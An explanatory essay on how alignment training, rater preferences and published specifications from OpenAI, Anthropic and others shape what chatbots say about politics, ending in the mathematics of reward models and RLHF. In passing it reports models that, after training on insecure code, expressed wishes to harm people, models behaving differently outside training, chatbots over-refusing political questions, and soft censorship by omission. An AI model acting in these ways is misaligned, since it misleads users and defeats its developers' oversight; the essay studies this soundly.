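# How alignment training shapes what commercial language models say about politics

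## Alignment as a target for model behaviour

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Before a company releases a model, it uses alignment training to move the model's answers towards a target behaviour, such as being clear, polite and useful, and refusing to help build bombs. The target covers politics even if nobody wrote that part down, because people ask chatbots about abortion, immigration and taxes, and the chatbot has to respond in some way. It may argue one side, set out several, or decline, and training can make any of these responses more likely.

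### From base model to assistant

Development starts with pretraining. The developer collects a very large amount of text (web pages, scientific papers, computer code) and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how each passage continues. This produces a base model. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining text. Training the larger version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including roughly 47 days for the base model.

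To predict a text well, a model has to capture something about who is writing it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs some representation of how Obama argues, and to continue a quarrel on a web forum, it needs one for each participant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, compares the base model to an author with a large cast of characters. A base model can therefore reproduce many of the political voices in its training text, and the opening words largely determine which one appears.

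In *The Neutral Mask*, the political scientist Wendy Tam (2026) demonstrated this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 whose weights Meta has published. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base model and to the version that had gone through alignment training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It continued "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as if the civil liberties organisation had written the text. The aligned version completed the same openings with neutral descriptions, numbered lists and arguments for and against. Both versions gave much the same advice on cooking a steak.

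Pretraining text can contain many political voices without containing equal numbers from the left and right. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the pretraining text of three open model families. By their classification, it contained 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put American survey questions to three base models and got a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. How far base models lean before alignment training is therefore still disputed, though neither result shows that they have one consistent political character.

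Alignment training usually begins with example conversations in which an assistant responds well, written by people or another language model. The developer trains the base model to predict the assistant's responses, just as it was earlier trained to predict web pages. The next stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A rater, user or AI grader has picked the better answer in each pair, and training raises its probability relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is trained to predict raters' judgements, or from an automatic check, such as whether a calculation gives the right result.

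Developers align their models in different ways. Tam notes that Meta used no reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1. Olmo 3 went through all of these steps, but Ceron and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning data for its ordinary chat version consist mainly of mathematics and programming. The political tendencies it acquired after pretraining are therefore more likely to come from the example answers and the preference data. These datasets are only about 3 gigabytes and 0.8 gigabytes, compared with some 4 terabytes of pretraining text for the smaller Olmo 3 model.

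Marks and colleagues propose that so little material can change a model so much because alignment training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It reports finding an internal direction associated with assistant-like behaviour in the aligned versions of two open models, then pushing the corresponding base models along it. The base models began to complete phrases such as "My job is to" as helpful kinds of people would.

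On this account, training a model on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, which also affects its behaviour in other contexts. Marks and colleagues cite models that learned to write insecure code and then, in unrelated conversations, expressed wishes to harm people. A model trained only to be caring and professional might also acquire political habits that its developer did not intend. This extension to politics is conjecture, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

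### Two meanings of "aligned"

In one sense of the word, an aligned system does what somebody wants. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the standard formulation in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calling a system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He deliberately leaves out the problem of working out what is right. In the other sense, an aligned system has good values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the corresponding tasks: a technical one, getting values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative one, deciding which values belong there.

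A model can match its builder's target and still be politically one-sided. Suppose an association of restaurant owners commissions a chatbot whose target is to always argue against a higher minimum wage, and it does so in all ten thousand test conversations. It matches its target perfectly, but a trade unionist would call it a propaganda machine. The union could commission a chatbot that always argues the opposite, with equal technical success, and neither builder would have made an engineering mistake.

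*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it also takes account of everyone it affects. Its example is a social network whose recommendation system maximises user engagement. The developer learns that the system is sharply increasing political polarization but leaves it running. The system does what its developer asked but harms other people, so it is directly but not socially aligned. Social alignment is harder for political chatbots because the people they affect disagree about what is good for society.

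Gabriel argues that a developer cannot avoid the choice by letting the model learn values from people, because someone must still decide which people it learns from, what data represent them, and whether to leave out anyone whose conduct is plainly unethical. A record of what people prefer also does not establish what they ought to prefer. OpenAI takes a similar view of ethics and values in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on its published specification: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

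There is a good case for defining "alignment" narrowly, as matching a stated target, because outsiders can test for a match without resolving the endless argument over whether the target is good. OpenAI adds the political reason that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what benefits society, it would be judging morality for everyone. Critics can reply that "aligned" never sounds neutral, and that a company can get moral credit for hitting a target it chose. Even under the modest definition in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), consistency with user intentions and developer-designed policies, users and developers may want different things.

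*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends that researchers state the target behaviour separately from the moral idea they use to justify it, and that they avoid the phrase "human values" when they have measured only general preferences. The advice suits politics well, where "give both sides equal space" is a target and respect for the reader's independence is a reason for it. Someone who accepts that reason may still prefer a chatbot that states its conclusion openly and lets the reader push back.

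### Facts and contested topics

"What is the federal minimum wage in the United States?" is a factual question, and the answer is $7.25 an hour. "Should the minimum wage be raised?" is a contested topic, on which informed people disagree partly because they value different things. "Would a $15 minimum wage reduce employment?" falls between these two categories.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes instructions, written for an experiment, that tell a chatbot to argue against a $15 minimum wage. They supply a figure of 1.4 million lost jobs and attribute it to the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares estimates for Congress. Although the number of jobs a law destroys does not depend on anyone's values, this figure is a forecast based on assumptions that economists dispute, and the instructions give no range. A chatbot could quote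 it accurately and still mislead by leaving out what happens to the pay of workers who keep their jobs.

Even a perfect forecast of job losses would not settle the policy, because two people could accept the same number and still disagree about how many lost jobs a given rise in pay would justify. A developer can treat the jobs question as factual and require a range of estimates, or treat it as contested and require the arguments of both camps. Users will get noticeably different answers depending on the choice.

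### Slant, control and censorship

Complaints about chatbots' politics often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a model leans politically, that somebody made it lean that way, and that it is hiding something.

Slant is a measurable pattern in a model's answers. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as the positions it expresses under repeated questioning, much as political scientists place a legislator by recorded votes. They make no claim about inner beliefs, and they avoid the term "political bias" because it implies departure from a neutral point that nobody has been able to define. To demonstrate slant, researchers need to ask many questions, compare the answers with those of known groups or compare responses to opposing requests, and check that the result holds under rewording. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their instructions, most models' answers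 stayed broadly similar, but several models stopped taking positions once the researchers addressed them as language models.

The test format also matters. Tam observes that a questionnaire that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" leaves no room for a balanced reply, so a model may show a slant on the questionnaire but list both sides in conversation. A claim of slant should therefore name the task where the slant appeared, and a single screenshot is weak evidence of slant.

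Control means that someone chose the pattern of answers. Evidence of that choice could be a written instruction, a system prompt, testimony from staff, or a change in the answers soon after an order. Measuring the answers alone cannot show that anyone chose them. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three model families before and after alignment training and found that all three moved towards the survey answers of strong Democrats. This links the shift to a stage of training, but it is equally consistent with a deliberate decision, the unexamined tastes of raters, or a side effect that nobody noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour its specification rules out, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

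A company can also control a model's political output without slanting it. Instructing the model to treat both parties alike is as much an exercise of control as instructing it to follow a party line.

Censorship is the withholding of information under authority. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, treat it as one kind of refusal. A model may refuse because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer; a refusal becomes censorship when it suppresses politically sensitive content, often because of outside norms, regulations or pressure. They call an explicit refusal of this kind hard censorship. In soft censorship, the model gives a fluent answer but omits information, frames it selectively or rewrites history.

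The form of a refusal can suggest where it came from. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned messages that replace the model's reply, and refusals that the model itself generates. An error or a canned message suggests a filter around the model, while a generated refusal suggests training or a system prompt. None of these shows who wanted the question left unanswered, since a company's legal concerns and a government's demands can lead to the same refusal. To support a charge of censorship, an investigator should show that the model answers comparable questions to which no authority objects, and then connect the refusal to a law, an order or outside pressure. Soft censorship is harder to prove because the investigator also needs a reference account to identify what the model left out. It resembles slant in this respect, but unlike slant it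 is linked to an authority.

### One question, from base model to chatbot

A base model asked "Should the minimum wage be raised?" may not answer, because it has not learned to take turns in a conversation. It might continue the text with the next item in an opinion poll, or with an editorial from either side. At this stage, only the people who select and filter the pretraining text and, less directly, everyone who has published on the subject can change the odds of each continuation.

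Owners, managers and policy staff can then set the target by deciding whether the chatbot should lay out the main arguments, state a view, or stay off the subject. They may record the decision in a specification. If they record nothing, the people who write the example answers decide by default. A writer answering the minimum-wage question has to choose which argument comes first, how long each runs, and whose estimate of the effect on jobs to quote. One reply makes little difference, but a few thousand written with the same instincts can train the model to answer in the same way.

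Raters then compare drafts. Two drafts might both cover both sides, but one opens with low-paid workers and the other with small businesses. If raters prefer the first opening somewhat more often, training pushes the model towards it, even if no one at the company ever discussed it. The people who write the raters' guidelines or the principles for an AI grader can push the model the other way. Engineers also influence the result when they decide how much weight each score carries.

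After the company freezes the weights and releases the model, the answer can still change. Many chatbots belong to operators, businesses that build a product on another company's model and control its system prompt. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people who supported raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to oppose it, while opponents talked to one instructed to win their support. The two system prompts are nearly identical apart from swapping "oppose" and "support", so an operator has to change very little to make a model argue the other side. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, telling a model to argue one side moved users' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations without that instruction.

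OpenAI lists several layers of its products that users deal with besides the model, including memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. The staff who run such layers could block the minimum-wage question without retraining the model. Governments can influence the answer through any of these people, using laws, contract terms or informal pressure.

The user is the last to influence the answer, and can ask for the best case against a raise. Users can also change the answer without meaning to. Tam argues that signs of a person's party loyalty may build up in the model's internal state over a long conversation and shift a balanced answer towards what that person would like to hear. If so, a Democrat and a Republican could ask the same chatbot the same question and get different answers, even though no one at the company chose either answer.

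## What the written specifications say about politics

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long specifications of how their models should behave, which cover contested topics as well as bomb-making, privacy and tone of voice. OpenAI's Model Spec is easier to follow over time than Anthropic's because OpenAI has published successive versions since May 2024.

### Levels of authority

The company that trained a chatbot, the operator and the user can all give it instructions, and these may conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) therefore gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can switch them off. System rules also come from OpenAI but can differ between products or with the user's age. Instructions from developers (the Spec's word for operators) rank third, and those from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank last and are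 weak defaults.

The model is supposed to collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced. OpenAI's own defaults have a place in the same ranking. Only an explicit request from a user or developer can override a user-level default, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even though nobody mentioned swearing.

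The level of a political rule determines who can change it. "Assume an objective point of view" is a user-level default, so operators and users can both override it. An operator can tell the model to oppose affirmative action, and a user can ask for the case for limiting buildings to three storeys. A user who merely sounds conservative has not asked for a one-sided answer and should still get a balanced one. OpenAI gives operators less freedom inside ChatGPT, where customisation by third parties must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so context can override it. A cooking app's chatbot can turn away a question about an election because it is plainly off-topic, even if the operator has not forbidden politics.

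The ban on targeted manipulation of political views is a root rule, but it allows a good deal of persuasion. The model may write a speech urging everyone to vote for a candidate, but not a letter designed to win 32-year-old Black men over to abortion bans. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says which candidate he is leaning towards and asks the model to change his view. The approved answer offers information on subjects he cares about and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

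Most of the rules come with worked examples like this one. Each gives a prompt and one or more answers that OpenAI labels as compliant or as a violation, often with a short comment. The examples narrow down vague words in the rules, such as "objective". The approved answer on raising taxes on the wealthy illustrates that word with a paragraph of benefits, a paragraph of costs, and a sentence about weighing revenue, efficiency and fairness.

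Some of the examples settle political questions. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves a warm yes. It rejects an answer that brings up the nation's unfinished work for marginalized communities, objecting to its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism". Many conservatives would welcome that decision. A progressive could reply that the cheerful answer also takes a position on how people should remember the country's history, and that OpenAI recognizes only the rejected answer as political. But the user did ask for reassurance, which is a fair reason to leave out the criticism.

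### The Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

The May 2024 version had two main defaults for contested topics, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Under the second, the model was supposed to inform people without influencing them, which is hard because information often changes minds. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that a machine trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would end up lying to stop them from changing their minds. A model can avoid this by treating the rule as a limit on what it tries to do, so that it can still give an accurate answer that may persuade somebody.

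In January 2025 OpenAI published an "economic blueprint", a set of policy proposals for the United States. An early version said that AI models should aim to be "politically unbiased by default". The journalist Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch that the company had removed the phrase. A spokesperson said the edit was meant to streamline the document, and that other OpenAI documents, including the Model Spec, already covered objectivity.

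The explanation is accurate as far as it goes, since the Spec had contained the objectivity default for eight months. But "unbiased" describes a result that outsiders could test for and find missing, while "assume an objective point of view" is an instruction that operators and users may override. Dropping the phrase left OpenAI with the easier commitment to keep, whether or not anyone there intended this.

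A month later the company rewrote the Spec at much greater length. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, emphasized intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI also intended the new version to list every reason for its models to refuse a request, and political sensitivity is not on the list. The October 2025 text makes this explicit by calling a refusal to discuss a polarizing subject "itself a form of agenda", on the grounds that silence endorses the status quo.

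OpenAI also replaced the rule about changing minds with "Don't have an agenda", which forbids the model to steer people towards a goal of its own, including by hiding relevant facts or selectively omitting viewpoints. The new rule allows persuasion if the user asked for it. By October 2025, if a user wrote that taxes are bad and challenged the model to change their mind, the model was supposed to give arguments for taxes. OpenAI labels it a violation to reply that the user is entitled to an opinion and the model isn't there to convince anyone, although the 2024 default recommended a similar reply.

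The 2025 text also covers censorship. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and add that China still censors discussion of them. The rejected answers include a refusal and a fluent paragraph about the square's cultural importance that never mentions 1989. The second is soft censorship, as Yadav, Ortu and colleagues use the term. Where local law requires the model to leave something out, OpenAI wants every affected answer to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. This rule would make the censorship visible without preventing it, though a government that objects to a subject may also object to the notice.

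OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. This version groups the guidance under five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. The specification keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but they must do so explicitly, and the model should not infer such a request from guesses about what they want to hear.

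This is only a small change to the written rule, because the objectivity default already required an explicit request in 2025. It matters more now because the new version has a section on using past conversations and memories to work out what people want. A model with a record of a user's donations to a party could easily infer that the user would prefer that party's account of a tax bill. Tam suspected that this kind of drift might happen within a single long conversation. OpenAI rules out such inferences for politics but encourages the model to use the same kind of evidence elsewhere.

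Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The chain of command is fundamentally the same, as are the "red lines", which include a promise not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. The description of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking applicable laws. Most of the detailed style guidance is gone, along with much of two sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz regrets losing those, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

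Two additions could affect political answers. One is a default of following relevant social norms, which is harmless for a condolence letter but less clear on subjects such as pronouns, where people disagree about the norm itself. The other is a passage on human agency, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" but allows the model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked. A model could raise overlooked consequences more often for a vote for one party than for the other, even if each reminder looked reasonable on its own.

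### Approximations of neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose techniques for approximating it. Four of these apply to individual answers. The model can decline the question (refusal), reply but stay away from the political part (avoidance), set out the range of reasonable views (reasonable pluralism), or give an answer that leans one way and tell the user so (transparency).

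If a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, a model that refuses would reply that it doesn't discuss politics, and one that avoids the question might explain when Congress last changed the rate. A pluralist model would give the main arguments and the disputed estimates of job losses. A transparent model could argue for the raise and add that this view is more common on the left. Refusal and avoidance carry little risk of persuading anyone, but the user learns little from them. Pluralism is more informative, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Transparency doesn't require that decision, but it depends on the model correctly identifying its own slant.

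OpenAI's default is reasonable pluralism, and it rejects both refusal and avoidance as general policies, as the Tiananmen examples show. It asks for less transparency when an operator changes that default. If an operator instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, the approved answer is for the model to argue against it as though this were the chatbot's own opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the operator changed the default, and relies on its usage policies to deal with operators who intentionally deceive people.

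The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also makes pluralism the default. Anthropic wants Claude to provide balanced information on political questions, choose neutral words over loaded ones, and be willing to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Claude should generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as professionals who serve the public usually do. Operators can adjust these defaults. Anthropic requires several perspectives only on questions that lack an empirical or moral consensus, and it expects factual accuracy even on sensitive subjects.

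Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as a document about character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 revision widened the contrast. Rules with labelled examples are easier for outsiders to test, because they can give the model the same prompt and compare its response with the example. A description of a fair-minded professional may carry over better to questions nobody anticipated, particularly if Marks and colleagues are right that alignment training works by refining a character. But it also leaves more to the model's judgement and gives critics fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

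Other developers publish less. Google's overview of its Gemini app describes a chatbot that offers multiple perspectives on subjective topics, which is pluralism again. In 2024, however, Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections and sent users to its search engine, which is refusal. Both approaches would have applied to a question about a candidate's tax plan. They can coexist if Google thinks that a mistake about a candidate is more dangerous than a mistake about a policy.

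When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and said it wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that the model refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3. The announcement is a few paragraphs long and contains nothing like the Spec's worked examples. Meta had more detailed rules that it did not publish. In August 2025 Reuters obtained a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say.

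In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok. In a version from that July, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy and to assume that subjective viewpoints taken from the media are biased. The first instruction is pluralist, but the second contains a political judgement, because distrust of the media is much more common on the right in the United States. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications, a published system prompt shows the exact words that the model receives, but it doesn't show the instructions given to raters or AI graders during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that Microsoft also published a rulebook, in September 2026.

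### One question under two specifications

Suppose a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" This is a contested topic, and the user has asked for the model's own opinion.

OpenAI gives two acceptable answers. In one, the model replies that it has no opinions on the matter, offers to present varying perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it calls the topic complex and says that proponents think the policy levels the playing field for groups that suffered historical inequality, while critics consider it discrimination to favour people for their group identity. The second answer is more useful because the first makes the user ask again before learning anything.

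Anthropic's constitution contains no model answer to this question, but its principles suggest how Claude would respond. The constitution calls for balanced information in neutral language on topics that lack a moral consensus, as this one does, so Claude would probably produce something close to OpenAI's second answer. It is less clear that Claude would give the first, which claims to have no opinion. Anthropic's standard of honesty is that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Claude could openly decline to give an opinion, but saying it has none would be a claim about itself, and it is far from obvious whether that claim is true. OpenAI treats that claim as an acceptable way of staying neutral.

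If the user then asks for the best case against affirmative action, both companies want the model to write it. If the user asks whether minority admissions at Berkeley fell after California banned racial preferences, the question is factual, and both want the model to answer directly that they fell sharply when the ban took effect there in 1998. A supporter of the ban might want the model to mention graduation rates, which an opponent might see as an excuse. Neither document specifies how much of this context the reply should include.

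The documents differ more over an operator who orders the model to oppose affirmative action. In OpenAI's example, the model complies. Anthropic wants Claude to follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, but not to let operators turn it against users' basic interests. Claude could clearly follow the order on a debating app, but a site that presented itself as an impartial guide to university admissions would be a harder case under the constitution. OpenAI would be more likely to deal with such a site by acting against the operator's account.

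### False balance

If a chatbot gives equal space to the evidence that humans are warming the climate and to the claim that they aren't, a reader may conclude that scientists are evenly divided. Balance can also make an indefensible moral position look respectable. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the 2024 version on the forum LessWrong, includes the charge of "bothsidesism" and calls the approach well-intentioned but crude.

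Both developers say they never asked their models to give opposing views equal space on every question. OpenAI tells the model to favour the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, and to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just answer yes. Anthropic treats giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

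This answers the climate example but works less well where people disagree about which kind of question they are looking at. In the United States of 1850, many educated people defended slavery, and a chatbot applying today's rules to the opinions of that time would have presented their arguments as one side of a debate. Slavery is an exception now because that debate has ended. OpenAI concedes that its principle is controversial because the model may stay neutral "on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive". Someone who believes that abortion is murder, or that banning it violates a fundamental right, would make abortion an exception too, but OpenAI has decided not to.

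OpenAI also asks the model to divide space among the views it includes according to each position's "level of acceptance and evidential support", but these two criteria can conflict. Many voters believe that rent control makes housing more affordable overall, and most economists who study it disagree. The model would give most of the space to the popular view if acceptance counts for more, and to the economists' view if evidence does. The Spec gives no formula for combining the two and does not specify whose acceptance counts. The LessWrong discussion raises the same worry, that popular opinion seems to determine attention and truth. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* also suggests making the model much more careful about separating facts from values. In the rent example, the model would report what economists find about supply and prices, and let the reader decide how much protection current tenants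 deserve at the expense of future ones.

Choosing background facts causes similar trouble. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, a response to the February 2025 version, called it "naive or disingenuous" to imply that important context can be kept apart from controversy. An answer about policing could begin with crime figures or with a history of police misconduct. Both may be accurate and relevant, but they would leave readers with different impressions.

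Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, thinks "objectivity" is too incoherent to be useful. He proposes judging an answer on a controversial topic by how many people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective. A good answer has the highest approval possible while getting the same percentage from each side, a standard he calls maximum equal approval. Suppose 85 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives consider one answer on immigration fair, while 65 percent of each group consider another fair. The second is better by this standard, although both have the same average.

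Stray's test has the advantage that researchers could apply it by asking people, without first agreeing on what objectivity means. But it depends on a topic having identifiable sides, and on many subjects a two-party split would leave out most of the world. An answer could also score better by omitting a true fact that one side dislikes. Stray doesn't think accuracy is enough, since people can deceive using only true facts, but an answer that passes his test would still need a separate check for accuracy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts do require accuracy, though they are less precise about fairness.

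### How far the text binds training

A specification describes what a company intends, and models can fall short of it. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admitted the same about the October 2026 version, and also reports new training methods meant to help models learn the five values. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but fell short on emotionally charged ones, where they showed moderate political bias.

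OpenAI says that the public version of its Spec may also leave out some details, but that it is fully consistent with what the company intends. OpenAI has more detailed policies for some of the rules, and it can add system messages that neither operators nor users see. It has promised to be open about significant changes of this kind in ChatGPT, especially where they affect fundamental rights. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because they can see the answers and the Spec but not the instructions to raters or the full set of training examples. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company says it also trains some specialised models to which the document does not fully apply.

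Publishing a specification still constrains a company to some extent. A journalist who finds ChatGPT refusing to discuss a massacre can point to the rule it breaks, and OpenAI then has to call the refusal a mistake or change the rule in public. OpenAI writes that the Spec contains public commitments about both the intent behind its training and behaviour that outsiders can measure. The company also asks for objections, and it adopted some changes after a survey of more than 1,000 people, described in its *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI can still drop a rule that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version.

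A revised text also has no immediate effect on models already in use, because OpenAI tells each model to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones. The wording OpenAI published in October 2026 can therefore affect the answers users get only through further training, in which raters, AI graders and engineers have to turn sentences about objectivity into scores for particular answers.

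## How rater judgements become a training signal

Training uses example answers and scores, so a company that wants objective answers needs somebody to write some and judge many more. Human raters originally did this work. AI graders now do part of the judging, but the mathematics is much the same. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is still one of the most detailed public accounts of the procedure. It describes InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

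### Guidelines and example answers

Raters start from written guidelines. OpenAI asked its raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and it published excerpts from the guidelines it used for final testing. Politics comes up only in passing in these excerpts. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and OpenAI treats an answer that refutes the premise as good and one that calls the matter unclear as misleading. In borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That advice is sensible for judging a rewritten email, but the published excerpts contain no rule about balance between political views, so raters comparing two answers about the minimum wage can choose the one they find more congenial.

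OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. If a user asked for a slanted article about immigration, a skilfully written one could score well under the first instruction and badly under the second.

The raters also wrote example answers. OpenAI collected such answers for about 13,000 training prompts, some from customers and some written by the raters, and trained its base model, GPT-3, to reproduce the answers. The later steps started from the resulting model.

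### Comparisons and the reward model

Comparing answers is often easier than writing good ones. OpenAI showed raters four to nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

To turn pairs into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out along with the rest of the standard method. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

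P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt, and r(x, A) is the reward, a number that measures how good answer A is as a reply to x. exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. The formula is therefore equivalent to σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

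Nobody can observe these rewards directly, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. It is usually a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. Training adjusts its weights to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

In each comparison, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. The average runs over all comparisons in the preference data, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher reward than the rejected one, and large when the rejected answer gets the higher reward.

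In the earlier minimum-wage example, draft A opens with low-paid workers and draft B with small businesses. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the reward gap that fits this split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. A rater who prefers A for its writing and a rater who prefers it for its politics contribute the same label, so the reward model cannot distinguish between the two reasons.

To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data rarely contain a 60/40 split on any one pair. The reward model has to learn the split from many similar pairs in which raters chose one kind of opening somewhat more often than the other.

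### The reinforcement learning objective

In the reinforcement learning step, the developer uses the reward model's scores to look for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π(y | x) stands for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives it. The average runs over the training prompts and the answers that π produces for them. The positive number β is the penalty weight. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point:

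KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of (log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x))

This is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ seldom gave. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those the raters saw. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, or towards repeating one high-scoring answer. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. For some versions it also added a term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text.

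The best possible model under this objective, written here as π₁, has an exact formula:

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is far too large a sum to compute, but it drops out when one compares two answers:

π₁(A | x) / π₁(B | x) = (π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)) · exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

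### What happens to a 60/40 split

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1. With β = 1, the second factor is exp(0.405), or 1.5. The optimal model then gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, the same proportions in which the raters would choose them.

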